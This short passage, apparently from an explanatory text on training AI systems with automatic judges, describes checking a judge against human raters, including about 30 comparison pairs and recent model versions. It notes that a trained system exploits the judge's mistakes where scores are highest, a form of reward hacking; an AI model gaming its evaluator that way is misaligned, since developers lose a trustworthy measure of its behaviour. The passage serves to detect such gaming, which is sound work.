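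None of these measures guarantees that the judge still agrees with people, so developers need to check it against human raters from time to time. These checks should include the behaviours that the judge scores most highly, because that is where a system will have exploited the judge's mistakes. They should also include pairs of recent versions of the system, since the Navigation Turing Test showed that a judge can recognise people well and still rank machines badly.

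About 30 pairs are enough for such a check to distinguish a judge that agrees with the majority of raters on three pairs out of four from one that chooses at random, provided that each pair has enough raters to give a clear majority. If the judge agrees with people about old versions but not about new ones, the developers should collect fresh ratings before they continue training.
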